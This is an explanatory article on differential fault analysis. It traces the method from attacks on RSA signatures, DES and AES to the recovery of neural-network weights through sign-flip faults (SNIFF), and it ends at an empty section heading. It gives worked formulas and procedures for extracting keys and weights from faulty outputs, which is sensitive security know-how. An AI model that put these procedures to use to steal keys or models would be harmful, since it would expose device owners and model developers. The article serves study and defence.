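# Differential fault analysis of neural network inference

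## What is a fault attack, and where can a fault strike a neural network?

Differential fault analysis is a method for recovering a secret from a device by causing or observing errors in its computation. The attacker obtains two results of the same computation, one correct and one faulty, and works out the secret from the difference. The method comes from cryptography. In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* that a single faulty signature can be enough to reveal the secret key of RSA, a widely used public-key system, on devices such as smartcards that compute signatures by a common shortcut. In a neural network, the secret is the weights, the numbers it learned in training. The question is whether an attacker can recover them in a similar way from the network's faulty results.

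The cryptographic attack began as theory. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton developed it at Bellcore, an American telecommunications research company. In 1996 Bellcore published a question-and-answer sheet that compared a faulty computation to a Freudian slip, from which a listener infers something the speaker wanted to hide. At that point the researchers had tried their algorithm only on made-up faulty results. The longer journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), still described the attacks as theoretical. Experimenters have since carried out such attacks on real chips, and *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) counts them among the main ways of recovering a cipher's key.

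Weights are worth stealing because the data, labels and training needed to produce them are expensive, and a competitor with a copy avoids that expense. The attacker often has physical access to the device as well. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose buyer gets the chip that runs its networks and has unlimited time to work on it.

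### Faults and fault models

A fault is a physical or logical error that makes hardware compute or store a wrong value. Boneh and colleagues sorted faults by their source. Latent faults are undetected bugs in hardware or software, such as the division error in one of Intel's processors, which gave a wrong quotient on rare inputs. Transient faults are random glitches caused by heat, static electricity or an unsteady power supply. Induced faults occur when an adversary who has the device makes it malfunction. Boneh and colleagues expected induced faults not to be worthwhile for an attacker, since most smartcards had tamper sensors. Research on neural networks, by contrast, mostly assumes an attacker who injects faults on purpose, for example with a laser, an electromagnetic pulse or a disturbed clock or supply voltage.

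Similar faults can also occur naturally. In *SoK*, an introduction to the field, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an election computer that counted 4,096 extra votes, which they attribute to a cosmic ray. Flipping a single bit in a counter can produce exactly this error, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12.

Engineers also use "transient" to describe how long a fault lasts, which is its usual meaning in work on neural networks. A transient fault affects one computation, a persistent fault lasts until the device reloads the corrupted value, and a permanent fault is a lasting hardware defect.

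An attacker who wants to reason backwards from a wrong output needs a fault model: an assumption about which value the fault changes, how, when, and for how long. Without one, a wrong output shows only that something went wrong. These are the usual types:

| Fault type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bit flip | One bit takes the opposite value: 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0 |
| Bit-set | A 0 becomes 1; a 1 stays 1 |
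| Bit-reset | A 1 becomes 0; a 0 stays 0 |
| Random byte | One byte takes a new value that the attacker does not know |
| Stuck-at | A bit keeps a fixed value whatever the circuit writes to it |
| Instruction skip | The processor passes over one or more instructions |
| Instruction change | The processor executes a different instruction from the one in the program |

A bit flip always causes an error, but a bit-set causes one only if the bit was 0. The attacker can therefore learn something even from an unchanged result, as Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*. The types also differ in difficulty. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, regard the flip of one chosen bit as the most advanced fault and the random byte as the most practical way to corrupt data. Cryptographers usually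 also assume that the attacker causes exactly one fault per computation.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and inference, which means running the trained network on an input to get an output, repeats one small piece of arithmetic in all of them. A neuron takes inputs I₁ to Iₙ, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, b:

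y = b + I₁w₁ + I₂w₂ + … + Iₙwₙ

In the inner layers an activation function then transforms the sum. The standard choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. Older networks often use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−y)), or the hyperbolic tangent. The result, an activation, becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer of a classifier produces one sum per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the m logits into probabilities:

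pⱼ = exp(yⱼ) / (exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(yₘ))

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Every logit appears in the softmax denominator, so an error in one logit changes all the probabilities.

A neuron in the last layer with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.25 has a sum of 0.25 + 1 − 0.25 = 1. If there are two other classes and both have a logit of 0, the softmax gives this neuron's class a probability of about 0.58. If a fault reverses the sign of the first product, the sum becomes −1 and the probability falls to about 0.16. The logit changes by −2 × I₁w₁, where I₁ is the first input and w₁ is its weight, so for someone who knows the input, the change depends only on the weight.

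### Where a fault can enter

In *SNIFF*, Breier and colleagues identified each point in this formula where a fault can enter. An error in an input spreads furthest if it occurs at the output of the previous layer, because every neuron in the current layer uses that value. If it occurs at a single multiplication, it affects only one neuron.

In an ordinary, fully connected layer, a faulty weight affects just one neuron. Convolutional layers, which are commonly used for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position of the picture, so one wrong stored weight can cause errors at all of them. An error e in a weight changes the sum by I × e, where I is the input to that weight, so it has no effect when the input is 0, which happens often after a ReLU. An error in the bias shifts the sum by the same amount for every input. A fault in the product changes one term of the sum, and a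 fault in the finished sum can change it by any amount the number format allows.

A fault can also strike the activation function, at least where ordinary software computes it. In *DeepLaser*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018) used a laser to make a microcontroller, a small general-purpose chip, skip single instructions inside these functions. In ReLU, the chip skipped the jump past the code for negative sums, so the output was always 0. In the sigmoid, it skipped the negation of the exponent and returned 1 − a instead of the correct output a. The same kind of skip made the hyperbolic tangent return −a. The sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent faults leave an exact relation between the correct and faulty outputs, while the ReLU fault erases the value.

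Skipping an instruction elsewhere in the program can remove far more than one number. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023), Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues attacked the loop over the 32 filters of a convolutional layer. A filter is one such shared set of weights. They made the processor skip one jump, which ended the loop early, so the later filters never ran. Ending the loop about halfway hardly reduced accuracy, probably because the network had more filters than it needed. Ending it at the first filter reduced accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes.

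### What one wrong bit does to a number

How far a wrong bit moves a weight depends on the number format and on the bit's place in it. A floating-point number has a sign bit s, an exponent e and a fraction m, called the mantissa. In the 32-bit format its value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e−127) × 1.m

with 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to 7. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 and 10.

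*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect of flipping each bit. Flipping the sign bit turns x into −x, an error of twice its size. Flipping a mantissa bit changes x by at most half its size, and each lower position has half the effect of the one above it, down to about one part in eight million for the lowest bit of the 32-bit format. Flipping exponent bit p, counted from 0 at the low end, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p). For bit 3 the factor is 256, so one flip can turn 2.43 into 622.08. For the top bit, number 7, the factor is 2^128, and 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10^38. Any number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top bit, so flipping that bit always increases the magnitude. If the magnitude is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number", a code for an undefined result.

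Quantised models store their weights as small integers, typically 8 bits wide. The usual rule divides the real value by a scale S and rounds, sometimes after adding an offset. Signed integers use two's complement, in which the top bit is worth −128 and the others 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the range is −128 to 127. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 4, and flipping its top bit gives −123. A single flip changes the weight by at most 128 steps of size S, or about 0.5 in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5.

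Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit two's complement integer, often called its sign bit, moves the value by 128, so 5 becomes −123. In floating point, flipping the sign bit turns a weight w into −w, a change of −2w, from which an attacker can work out the whole weight. The integer flip reveals only one bit, because the change is always 128 steps and only its direction depends on the weight.

Integer weights also tolerate faults better than floating-point weights. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) aimed electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers in four formats. The floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy after a single injection, while an 8-bit integer version of VGG-11, a fairly large network, still classified around 70% of the images correctly. The density of faulty bits was about the same in all formats, so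 the difference came mainly from what the bits represent in each format.

### From the neuron to the chip

An accelerator is a chip built or used to run neural networks fast, and its hardware stores or computes each part of the formula. The full set of weights usually sits outside the processor in DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, or in HBM, a stacked version of DRAM. In the TPU-like accelerator in *DRIFT* (2026), which is typical, DRAM holds the weights, a smaller and faster memory on the chip (SRAM) holds the portion in use, and arrays of arithmetic units do the multiplying. The TPU is Google's accelerator. Its first version, which *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes, had 8 GiB of DRAM for weights. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, one array in the current chips has 256 × 256 multiply-and-add units. The units form a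 systolic array, meaning that they pass values to their neighbours at each clock tick, which avoids many reads from the on-chip memory.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes the arithmetic in an 8-bit design of this kind. A unit multiplies an 8-bit activation by an 8-bit weight and adds the product to a running total in a 32-bit register. An accumulator collects the totals and adds the bias. A rounding stage then shifts the result to the right, clips it to 8 bits and passes it to the activation function. In the paper's simulations of single bit flips, flips in the 8-bit registers had little effect, while flips in the 32-bit registers had a much larger one. On a small network for handwritten digits, a flip in the accumulator changed the predicted class in up to about 25% of cases. The product of two 8-bit numbers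 is at most 16,384 in size, but a flip in bit 20 of the accumulator changes the total by 1,048,576, so a model with 8-bit weights can still have very large errors in its sums. Rounding removes most flips in the lowest bits, and these leave the output unchanged. The highest rate of changed predictions fell to about 2.5% for a convolutional network on the same digits and rose to 30% for a similar network on a harder set of colour images.

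The location of a fault also determines how long it lasts. A wrong weight in DRAM corrupts every inference until the device reloads the model, while a wrong copy in the on-chip buffer lasts until the chip overwrites it. In the design that Jonckers and colleagues simulated, the weights stay in the array while the activations move through it, so a flipped weight register corrupts a whole series of multiplications, and a flipped activation corrupts only those on its path. Faults can also strike the control logic. *ENFOR-SA* (2026), a fault simulation tool, covers the signals that mark a value as valid or make a unit pass it on. An error in one of these signals can corrupt a result even when every stored number is correct.

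Microcontrollers store a network's weights in Flash, a memory that holds its contents without power, and use SRAM for the computation. They run inference one instruction after another, which is why instruction skips appear mainly in work on these chips. Dumont and colleagues used a laser to set single bits to 1 while a microcontroller was reading its Flash memory. The stored data stayed intact, so the next read returned the correct value.

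### Breaking the output or learning the secret

Most research on faults in neural networks concerns integrity attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the network give wrong answers, either arbitrary or chosen, or to plant a backdoor that a special input triggers. A well-known example is the bit-flip attack of Rakin and colleagues, which cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% in simulation by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits. To find those 13 bits, the attacker must already know the network's secrets, because the search uses the weights and the gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the error.

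The other aim of a fault attack is to breach confidentiality by copying the model, which is called model extraction. Differential fault analysis is used for this. The copy may be exact (the same weights), functional (the same output for every input) or approximate (similar behaviour).

An attacker who wants to break the output does best with a large error, such as a flipped high bit in the exponent. The same flip is nearly useless for learning a weight, because it drives the softmax to 0 or 1, or to an invalid number, almost regardless of the weight's value. In 2018, Breier and colleagues used a laser to inject faults into the softmax function, but the chip returned either nothing or invalid values, and they could not determine what the fault had done. Recovering a weight requires a modest error of a known kind and the correct output for comparison.

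An attacker who doesn't use faults can still collect a network's inputs and outputs, but Hector and colleagues note that these alone are not enough to recover exactly the same weights. One reason is that swapping two neurons in an inner layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged, so no set of queries would let the attacker distinguish the two arrangements. A fault changes one number in a specific place, and an attacker who knows the place can try to work out what that number was.

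## How does a wrong output reveal a secret key?

RSA signatures show the principle most clearly, because a single wrong signature can be enough and the arithmetic is short. The signer chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, the modulus N, together with an exponent e. The signer also keeps a secret exponent d. For a message M, which is a number smaller than N, the signature is

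S = M^d mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Raising the signature to the power e undoes this step, so anyone can check a signature by computing S^e mod N and comparing the result with M. Anyone who knew p and q could also calculate d. RSA is therefore secure only if nobody can split N into its two primes.

A toy key has p = 7, q = 11 and N = 77, with e = 7 and d = 43. These exponents undo each other because 7 × 43 = 301, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The signature on the message 2 is 2^43 mod 77 = 30, and it verifies because 30^7 mod 77 = 2, the original message.

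### One wrong signature

With real keys, M^d mod N takes a long time to compute, so most devices compute the signature modulo p and modulo q separately. They then combine the two results with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which guarantees that the remainders modulo p and modulo q together determine the remainder modulo N. The numbers and exponents in each computation are half as long, and Boneh and colleagues calculate that the whole signature takes a quarter of the time.

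In the toy example, the mod-7 half gives 2 and the mod-11 half gives 8. The only number from 0 to 76 that leaves these two remainders is 30, the correct signature. Suppose a fault makes the mod-7 half give 5 instead of 2. The device then combines 5 with 8 and outputs 19.

The attacker asks for the same signature twice, once with the fault and once without, and gets 19 and 30. Both numbers leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 11, so their difference is a multiple of 11. They leave different remainders when divided by 7, so the difference is not a multiple of 7. The greatest common divisor (gcd) of the difference and the modulus is therefore the secret prime:

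gcd(30 − 19, 77) = gcd(11, 77) = 11

Dividing 77 by 11 gives the other prime, 7, and d can be computed from the two primes and e. Factoring a large N is hard, but a computer can find the gcd of two numbers with hundreds of digits almost instantly. In general, if S is the correct signature, Ŝ is the faulty one, and the fault is in the mod-p half, then gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q.

The attack works with any kind of error and any number of errors, as long as they all fall in the same half of the computation. Kaliski and Robshaw (1997) pointed out in *Comments on Some New Attacks on Cryptographic Devices* that a longer key does not make the attack harder.

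Arjen Lenstra, a cryptographer who read the first announcement, found that the attacker does not even need the correct signature. In a memo of September 1996 he used the public check instead. Raising the faulty signature to the power e gives 19^7 mod 77 = 68, where a correct signature would have given 2. The faulty signature is still right modulo 11, so 68 and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 11, but they leave different remainders when divided by 7. Hence

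gcd(68 − 2, 77) = gcd(66, 77) = 11

An attacker who knows the whole signed message and sees one faulty RSA signature on it can recover the secret key. Kaliski and Robshaw noted that the same attack would usually fail against RSA decryption, because the decrypted value is typically another key, which stays inside the device.

### RSA without the shortcut

If a device computes M^d mod N directly instead of in two halves, one fault no longer exposes a prime, but it can still expose a few bits of d. Boneh and colleagues attacked a method that reads the bits of d from lowest to highest and keeps two numbers, y and z. The first, y, starts as the message M, and the device squares it at every step. The second, z, starts at 1, and the device multiplies it by y whenever the current bit of d is 1. The final z is the signature.

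Suppose the device signs the message 3 with the same toy key. The exponent 43 is 101011 in binary. After four steps z is 47, leaving the two highest bits, 0 and then 1. The device skips the multiplication for the 0, and for the 1 it multiplies by 3^32 mod 77, which is 9. The result is 47 × 9 mod 77 = 38, the correct signature. If a fault flips the lowest bit of z after the fourth step, 47 becomes 46 and the device outputs 46 × 9 mod 77 = 29. The last multiplication turns the initial error of −1 into −9.

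The size of the final error thus depends on the bits of d that the device had yet to process. In general,

Ŝ = S ± 2^b × M^w mod N

where b is the position of the flipped bit and w is the value of the unprocessed part of d. The attacker guesses b, the sign and w, removes the supposed error from Ŝ, and raises the result to the power e. If this gives M, the guess was right. In the example, a guess of w = 32 and an error of −1 turns 29 back into 38, and 38^7 mod 77 is 3.

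If the fault occurred early in the computation, w is too long to guess. The attacker therefore starts with a signature in which the fault occurred near the end, when only a few of the highest bits remained. Once the attacker knows these bits, a signature with a slightly earlier fault leaves only the next few bits to guess, and so on down to the lowest. Because the attacker does not know when each fault occurred, they try every signature at every stage.

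This works if at least one fault falls in every stretch of m steps, where m is the longest block of bits the attacker will guess. For a modulus of n bits, (n/m) × log(2n) faulty signatures give at least an even chance of meeting this condition. Larger blocks require fewer signatures but more computing, since the work grows roughly as 2^m. With blocks of around ten bits, about n signatures are enough. The signatures can all be on different messages, and the attacker needs no correct signature for any of them.

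*Fault Attacks and Countermeasures* (Otto, 2004) corrects a small flaw in the published procedure. Adding zeros to a correct guess leaves w unchanged, so the same faulty signature also fits the longer guess, and after the first success the procedure could keep accepting zeros forever. Otto's version tests only guesses that end in 1 and discards each signature after use. If no guess fits, the next bit must be a 0.

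### Faults in identification schemes

Boneh and colleagues also attacked two schemes that let a device, such as a smartcard, prove its identity without revealing its secret. In both, the device picks a random number r, sends a disguised version of it, waits for a challenge, and then sends a response that combines r with the secret. The fault flips one bit of r while the device is waiting. The attacker acts as the checker and sends the challenge, so they know when the device is waiting and don't need to time the fault precisely.

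In the Fiat–Shamir scheme, the device holds several secret numbers and publishes their squares modulo N. It sends r², the checker picks some of the secrets, and the device answers with the product of r and those secrets. If a fault has changed r to r + E, the attacker can square the answer, divide out the published squares, and get (r + E)². Subtracting r² leaves 2rE + E². Since E is plus or minus a power of 2, there are few values to try, and the right one gives r and then the product of the secrets. A challenge that picks only one secret therefore reveals it. If the device refuses such challenges, the attacker can still work out the secrets from the products of a few different combinations. The attack needs as many faults as there are secrets, typically ten.

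The Schnorr scheme reveals less per fault. Its response is r + ts mod q, where s is the secret, t is the challenge and q is here a public prime. Flipping a bit of r adds or subtracts a power of 2, and the attacker can identify the exact change from the public values. The bit was 0 if the power was added and 1 if it was subtracted. Each run therefore reveals one bit of an r that the device never uses again. By sending the same challenge every time, the attacker collects sums of the same ts with different values of r, and can work out ts bit by bit once the faults have covered every position in r.

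For a modulus of 1,024 bits, the paper gives these estimates:

| Scheme | Fault | Faulty runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with the Chinese Remainder Theorem | Any error in one half | 1 |
| Ordinary RSA | One flipped bit at a random step | About 1,000 |
| Fiat–Shamir | One flipped bit in r | About 10 |
| Schnorr | One flipped bit in r | About 10,000 |

The Schnorr figure looks too high for common settings. The paper's theorem requires n × log(4n) runs, where n is the length of q in bits and log is the natural logarithm. That comes to about 8,500 runs for a 1,024-bit q, but the paper mentions that q may have only 160 bits, which gives about 1,000.

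### Differential fault analysis of ciphers

None of these attacks was originally called differential fault analysis. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir coined the name for their attack on DES, then the standard secret-key cipher. Boneh had said that the RSA attack exploits algebraic structure and that secret-key ciphers, which shuffle and substitute bits, would need a different algorithm. Within weeks, Biham and Shamir (1996) described one in *A New Cryptanalytic Attack on DES*. The full version, *Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems*, appeared in 1997. The name now also covers the RSA attack with two signatures. It fits Lenstra's version only loosely, because the attacker compares the faulty signature with the message instead of a second signature.

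DES encrypts data in 16 rounds. In each round it mixes half of the data with 48 bits derived from the key and passes the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which takes 6 bits. Biham and Shamir assumed that a fault flips one random bit of the data in a random round, and that the attacker can encrypt the same unknown text again without the fault. If the flip occurs in the last round, it reaches only one or two S-boxes. The attacker can see how the input and output of each affected table changed, tries all 64 values of the 6 key bits that enter it, and discards those that could not have caused the change. About four values remain on average. Other faults give other sets of candidates, and the true value appears in them most often.

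In a simulation on a personal computer, fewer than 200 ciphertexts were enough to recover all 48 key bits of the last DES round. The full key has 56 bits, so an attacker can find the other 8 in at most 256 trials. Triple DES, with its 168-bit key, took essentially the same number of ciphertexts, because an attacker who knows the last round's key can undo that round and then attack the one before it.

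The method is neater on AES, the successor to DES. Piret and Quisquater's *A Differential Fault Attack Technique against SPN Structures* (2003) assumes only that a fault changes one byte to a random value. AES keeps its data in a four-by-four square of bytes. A normal round replaces each byte using an S-box, shifts the rows of the square, mixes the four bytes of each column (MixColumns), and adds a round key using XOR (⊕), which adds bit by bit without carrying. The last round leaves out MixColumns.

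If a is a byte before the last S-box, S, and k is the key byte that the cipher adds afterwards, the output byte is c = S(a) ⊕ k. A fault that changes a to a* changes the output to c* = S(a*) ⊕ k. The attacker guesses k, works backwards through the S-box from both c and c*, and calculates the difference between a and a* that the guess implies. This difference depends on the guess because the S-box is not linear. With a linear S-box, the key would cancel. It also cancels in c ⊕ c*, so the difference between the outputs alone reveals nothing about k.

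To recognise the right guess, the attacker has to know which differences are possible. MixColumns is linear, so the way it spreads an error does not depend on the data. A fault that changes the top byte of a column by δ just before the last MixColumns produces errors of 2δ, δ, δ and 3δ in the four bytes of that column, using AES's byte arithmetic. With 255 possible values of δ and 4 possible positions for the wrong byte, a single-byte fault can produce only 1,020 of the more than 4 billion possible four-byte differences. The attacker guesses the four key bytes for this column and keeps the guesses that lead back to one of these 1,020 patterns.

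About 1,036 of the 2^32 guesses should remain after one pair of correct and faulty ciphertexts, and Piret and Quisquater's tests averaged 1,046. A second pair left a single candidate 98% of the time. Each fault of this kind involves only four of the sixteen key bytes, so recovering the whole key takes eight faults.

A fault one round earlier gives information on all sixteen key bytes. MixColumns spreads the wrong byte over one column, and the next round shifts these four wrong bytes into four different columns, where each causes the same kind of error pattern as the later fault. Two faulty ciphertexts are then enough for the whole 128-bit key. Piret and Quisquater's program took a few seconds on a PC, found a unique key in 77% of cases and never left more than 16 candidates. Earlier attacks that also relied on random byte errors had needed around 40 or 250 faulty ciphertexts. *Piret and Quisquater's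 DFA on AES Revisited* (Giraud and Thillard, 2010) extended the attack to the longer keys, with two faulty ciphertexts for 192 bits and three for 256.

The attacker usually cannot control where a fault lands but can easily spot one that occurs too late, because it leaves some output bytes unchanged. When one of the two faults occurred too early, the key-recovery program always returned no key, so the attacker could discard the pair and try another.

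### From theory to real chips

In 2001 Boneh and colleagues still knew of no published physical experiment with their attacks. But before the theory existed, pay-TV pirates were already using glitches, brief disturbances of the clock signal, to make smartcards send out the contents of their memory. They attacked the program that controlled the output and did not calculate anything from faulty results.

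In November 1996 Anderson and Kuhn argued in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis* that such glitches made Lenstra's version of the RSA attack practical. A card spends most of its time on the two halves of the computation, so almost any glitch that changes the output falls in one of them. They imagined a criminal shop whose payment terminal glitches the customer's card, factors the modulus, and sends the bank a correct signature, so that nobody notices. They were more sceptical of Biham and Shamir's proposal to flip single data bits with radiation. In *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (1997), they pointed out that many chips kept the key in the same memory as several kilobytes of program, so a random flip was more likely to crash the chip or produce a useless error. They thought it more realistic to make the processor skip a chosen instruction, and estimated that this would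 break DES with between one and ten faulty ciphertexts.

Kaliski and Robshaw, who worked at RSA's own laboratories, considered the attacks on block ciphers to be mainly of theoretical interest in 1997.

Experiments soon gave strong evidence that precise faults were feasible. In 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson's *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* reported setting and resetting individual bits in a microcontroller's memory with light from a $30 second-hand camera flash. *Optical and EM Fault-Attacks on CRT-based RSA* (2007) reported attacks on RSA with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, all using low-cost equipment. *How to Flip a Bit?* (2010) described repeatable single-bit laser faults on a microcontroller without countermeasures and noted that people often considered such faults unfeasible.

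The attack on RSA also works when a fault occurs by accident, with no attacker near the device. Boneh and colleagues had warned that a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, could expose its private key through one rare computer error in a signature. Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in billions of signatures from tens of millions of computers on the internet. In *Open to a fault* they reported that apparent hardware faults had been exposing private keys for years, and they calculated the keys of several organisations, including one of the ten most visited websites.

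### What the attacks depend on

These attacks use faults ranging from a chosen instruction to a random accident, but they rely on much the same properties of the cryptography.

- **A repeatable computation.** Common RSA signature formats use no randomness, so the same message always gives the same signature, and any difference must come from the fault. If the signer mixes a fresh random value into each message and does not reveal it, the attacker can neither get two signatures on the same number nor know which number the device signed. Partial knowledge can still be enough. Ryan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices*, recovered hundreds of keys from faulty signatures in SSH, a protocol for remote logins, although an eavesdropper there knows only part of the signed value.

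- **Known algebra.** The attacker knows every step except the key, and can calculate exactly how an error travels from the fault to the output. For RSA this comes from the rules of remainders, and for AES from the linear mixing step. Biham and Shamir showed that an attacker can do without some of this knowledge at a price. For an unknown cipher similar to DES, they reported that about 500 ciphertexts would reveal the general structure, and about 10,000 the contents of the S-boxes.

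- **A short, exact secret.** An AES key has 128 bits, and for RSA a single prime is enough. One fault can rule out almost all the possibilities, and when only a few bits are missing, the attacker tries every combination. The arithmetic uses whole numbers and never rounds, so even the smallest difference between two outputs is reliable information.

- **A way to test a guess.** RSA and the identification schemes publish values with which anyone can check a result, and the attacker uses the same values to check a guess about the key. A block cipher has no public key, but the attacker can see whether a guess leads back to an error that the fault could have caused. If a plaintext and its correct ciphertext are available, encrypting the plaintext with the supposed key settles the matter. All these tests run on the attacker's own computer, so millions of wrong guesses cost only computing time and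 require no further faults.

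## How can a wrong prediction reveal a weight?

The closest published counterpart of these attacks for neural networks is *SNIFF* ("sign bit flip fault"). The attacker runs the same input through a network twice, once normally and once with the sign of one number reversed, and compares the two predicted probabilities. Breier and colleagues proved that these probabilities are enough to calculate a secret weight exactly. Their proof covers only the last layer, and only if the attacker already knows all the earlier layers.

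### A public network with a secret last layer

This situation arises in transfer learning, a common way to build a network without training it all from scratch. A developer takes a published network already trained on a large set of images and replaces its last layer with a new one that has one output for each class of the new task. In the version that *SNIFF* attacks, the developer then trains only this new layer and leaves the others unchanged. This works well when the new task resembles the old one. The finished network consists of a large public part and a small secret layer.

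The attacker buys a few legal copies of a device that runs such a network and wants to copy the model to many other devices without paying for licences. They can choose the inputs, inject faults and read the probability that the softmax gives to each class. Because the early layers are public, the attacker can run them on their own computer to calculate the features I₁ to Iₙ, the numbers that enter the secret layer, for any image. With n features and m classes, the secret layer has n × m weights and m biases. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features, so a new last layer for ten classes has 20,480 weights and 10 biases.

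The *SNIFF* attacker knows both the input and the output of the secret layer. This is a much stronger position than that of an attacker on the last round of AES, who sees only the round's output.

### From a flipped sign to a weight

Let z be the probability of the class whose weight the attacker wants, y its logit, and B the sum of exp(yⱼ) over all the other classes. The softmax gives z = exp(y) / (exp(y) + B), and therefore

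1/z − 1 = B × exp(−y)

The left side is the odds against the class. If z is 0.2, for example, the odds against it are 4 to 1.

The logit y is a sum of products and a bias. One of these products, I × w, contains the weight w that the attacker wants. If A stands for everything else in the sum, then y = A + Iw and

1/z − 1 = B × exp(−A) × exp(−Iw)

The fault reverses the sign of the product, so the logit becomes A − Iw. The faulty probability z' then satisfies

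1/z' − 1 = B × exp(−A) × exp(Iw)

A and B contain all the other secret weights, but they are the same in both runs. Dividing the second equation by the first removes them:

(1/z' − 1) / (1/z − 1) = exp(2Iw)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by 2I gives the weight:

w = (1/(2I)) × ln((1/z' − 1) / (1/z − 1))

Suppose I = 2, w = 0.5, nothing else contributes to the sum, and the only rival class has a logit of 0. The logit of the correct class is 1 and its probability is 0.731. Reversing the sign makes the logit −1 and the probability 0.269. The odds against the class rise from 0.368 to 2.718, a factor of 7.39. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and dividing it by 2 × 2 gives the weight, 0.5. The neuron in the first section had the same I and w but two rival classes, so its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.16. The odds still change by a factor of 7.39, so the formula gives the same weight.

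The same calculation applies to a bias with I = 1, and any input will do. For a weight, the attacker needs an image for which the feature I is not 0, which they can find on their own computer without using the device. A misprint in the proofs equates B with z − exp(y), but the later steps use the correct sum and the theorems hold.

The formula gives the weight directly, so the attacker doesn't have to test guesses as in the attack on AES. This works because the size of the error depends on the weight. If a fault instead adds a fixed error e to the weight, the logit changes by I × e and the odds change by a factor that does not contain w, so the attacker learns e but nothing about the weight. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer weight has nearly the same drawback, because it always moves the weight by 128 steps. The formula therefore needs a format that stores the sign separately, as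 floating point does. A fault that removed the product from the sum would also work, because the logit would change by Iw instead of 2Iw.

### What the attack costs

Recovering each weight takes one fault and two runs of the network, one correct and one faulty. The last layer of the ResNet-50 example therefore needs 20,480 faults and 40,960 runs for the weights, plus 10 faults and 20 runs for the biases. The attacker can save almost half of the runs by reusing one correct run for every weight whose feature is not 0 for that image. This doesn't reduce the number of faults, because every weight enters the output through its own product, so each fault reveals only one weight. By comparison, two faults can be enough to recover a whole AES key.

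Each fault also has to hit the right multiplication. Breier and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller running a small network, and could distinguish the layers and the 20 multiplications of one neuron. An attacker could use such a measurement to time the fault. The measurement does not show that the fault would reverse exactly one sign, which depends on the hardware.

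A fault that hits the wrong product can give the attacker a believable but wrong weight. Suppose the attacker aims at the first product of the neuron in the first section, where the feature is 2 and the weight is 0.5, but hits the second, where the feature is 1 and the weight is −0.25. The formula then gives −0.25 × 1/2 = −0.125. The attacker has no public key to check this value against, but can repeat the attack with a different image and see whether the result changes, since a wrong weight varies with the ratio of the two features. A fault in the wrong class is easier to notice, because changing one logit leaves the ratios between the other classes' probabilities unchanged.

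### What the experiment measured

Breier and colleagues tested the formula on eleven published image networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced each network's last layer and trained the new one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The recovered weights differed from the true ones by at most 10⁻¹³, and the biases by about 10⁻¹⁴.

The researchers simulated these faults by reversing the signs of the weights in Keras, a software library for neural networks, rather than injecting faults into a chip. Several of them later contributed to a survey of physical attacks, *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, in which Batina, Bhasin and colleagues named the 2018 laser experiment on activation functions as the only practical fault attack on neural networks they knew of. The *SNIFF* experiment shows that the algebra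 is right and that a computer can carry it out with very little rounding error, but it doesn't measure how often a real fault would succeed.

The small error also depends on the number format. The researchers set the library to 64-bit floating point, while inference normally uses 32 bits or fewer. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. For a probability near 0.5 and a feature of size 1, this rounding alone can shift the calculated weight by about 10⁻⁷, which is too much to determine every bit of a typical 32-bit weight from one pair of runs.

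*SNIFF* recovers weights more precisely than two other attacks, but it solves an easier problem. The paper describes its precision as six orders of magnitude better than the state of the art, an attack that used only queries and recovered weights to within 9 × 10⁻⁷. That attack recovered both layers of a two-layer network, and the attacker knew neither beforehand. An attack based on electromagnetic measurements had a larger error, 2.5 × 10⁻³, but recovered a full network.

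### When the device rounds its outputs

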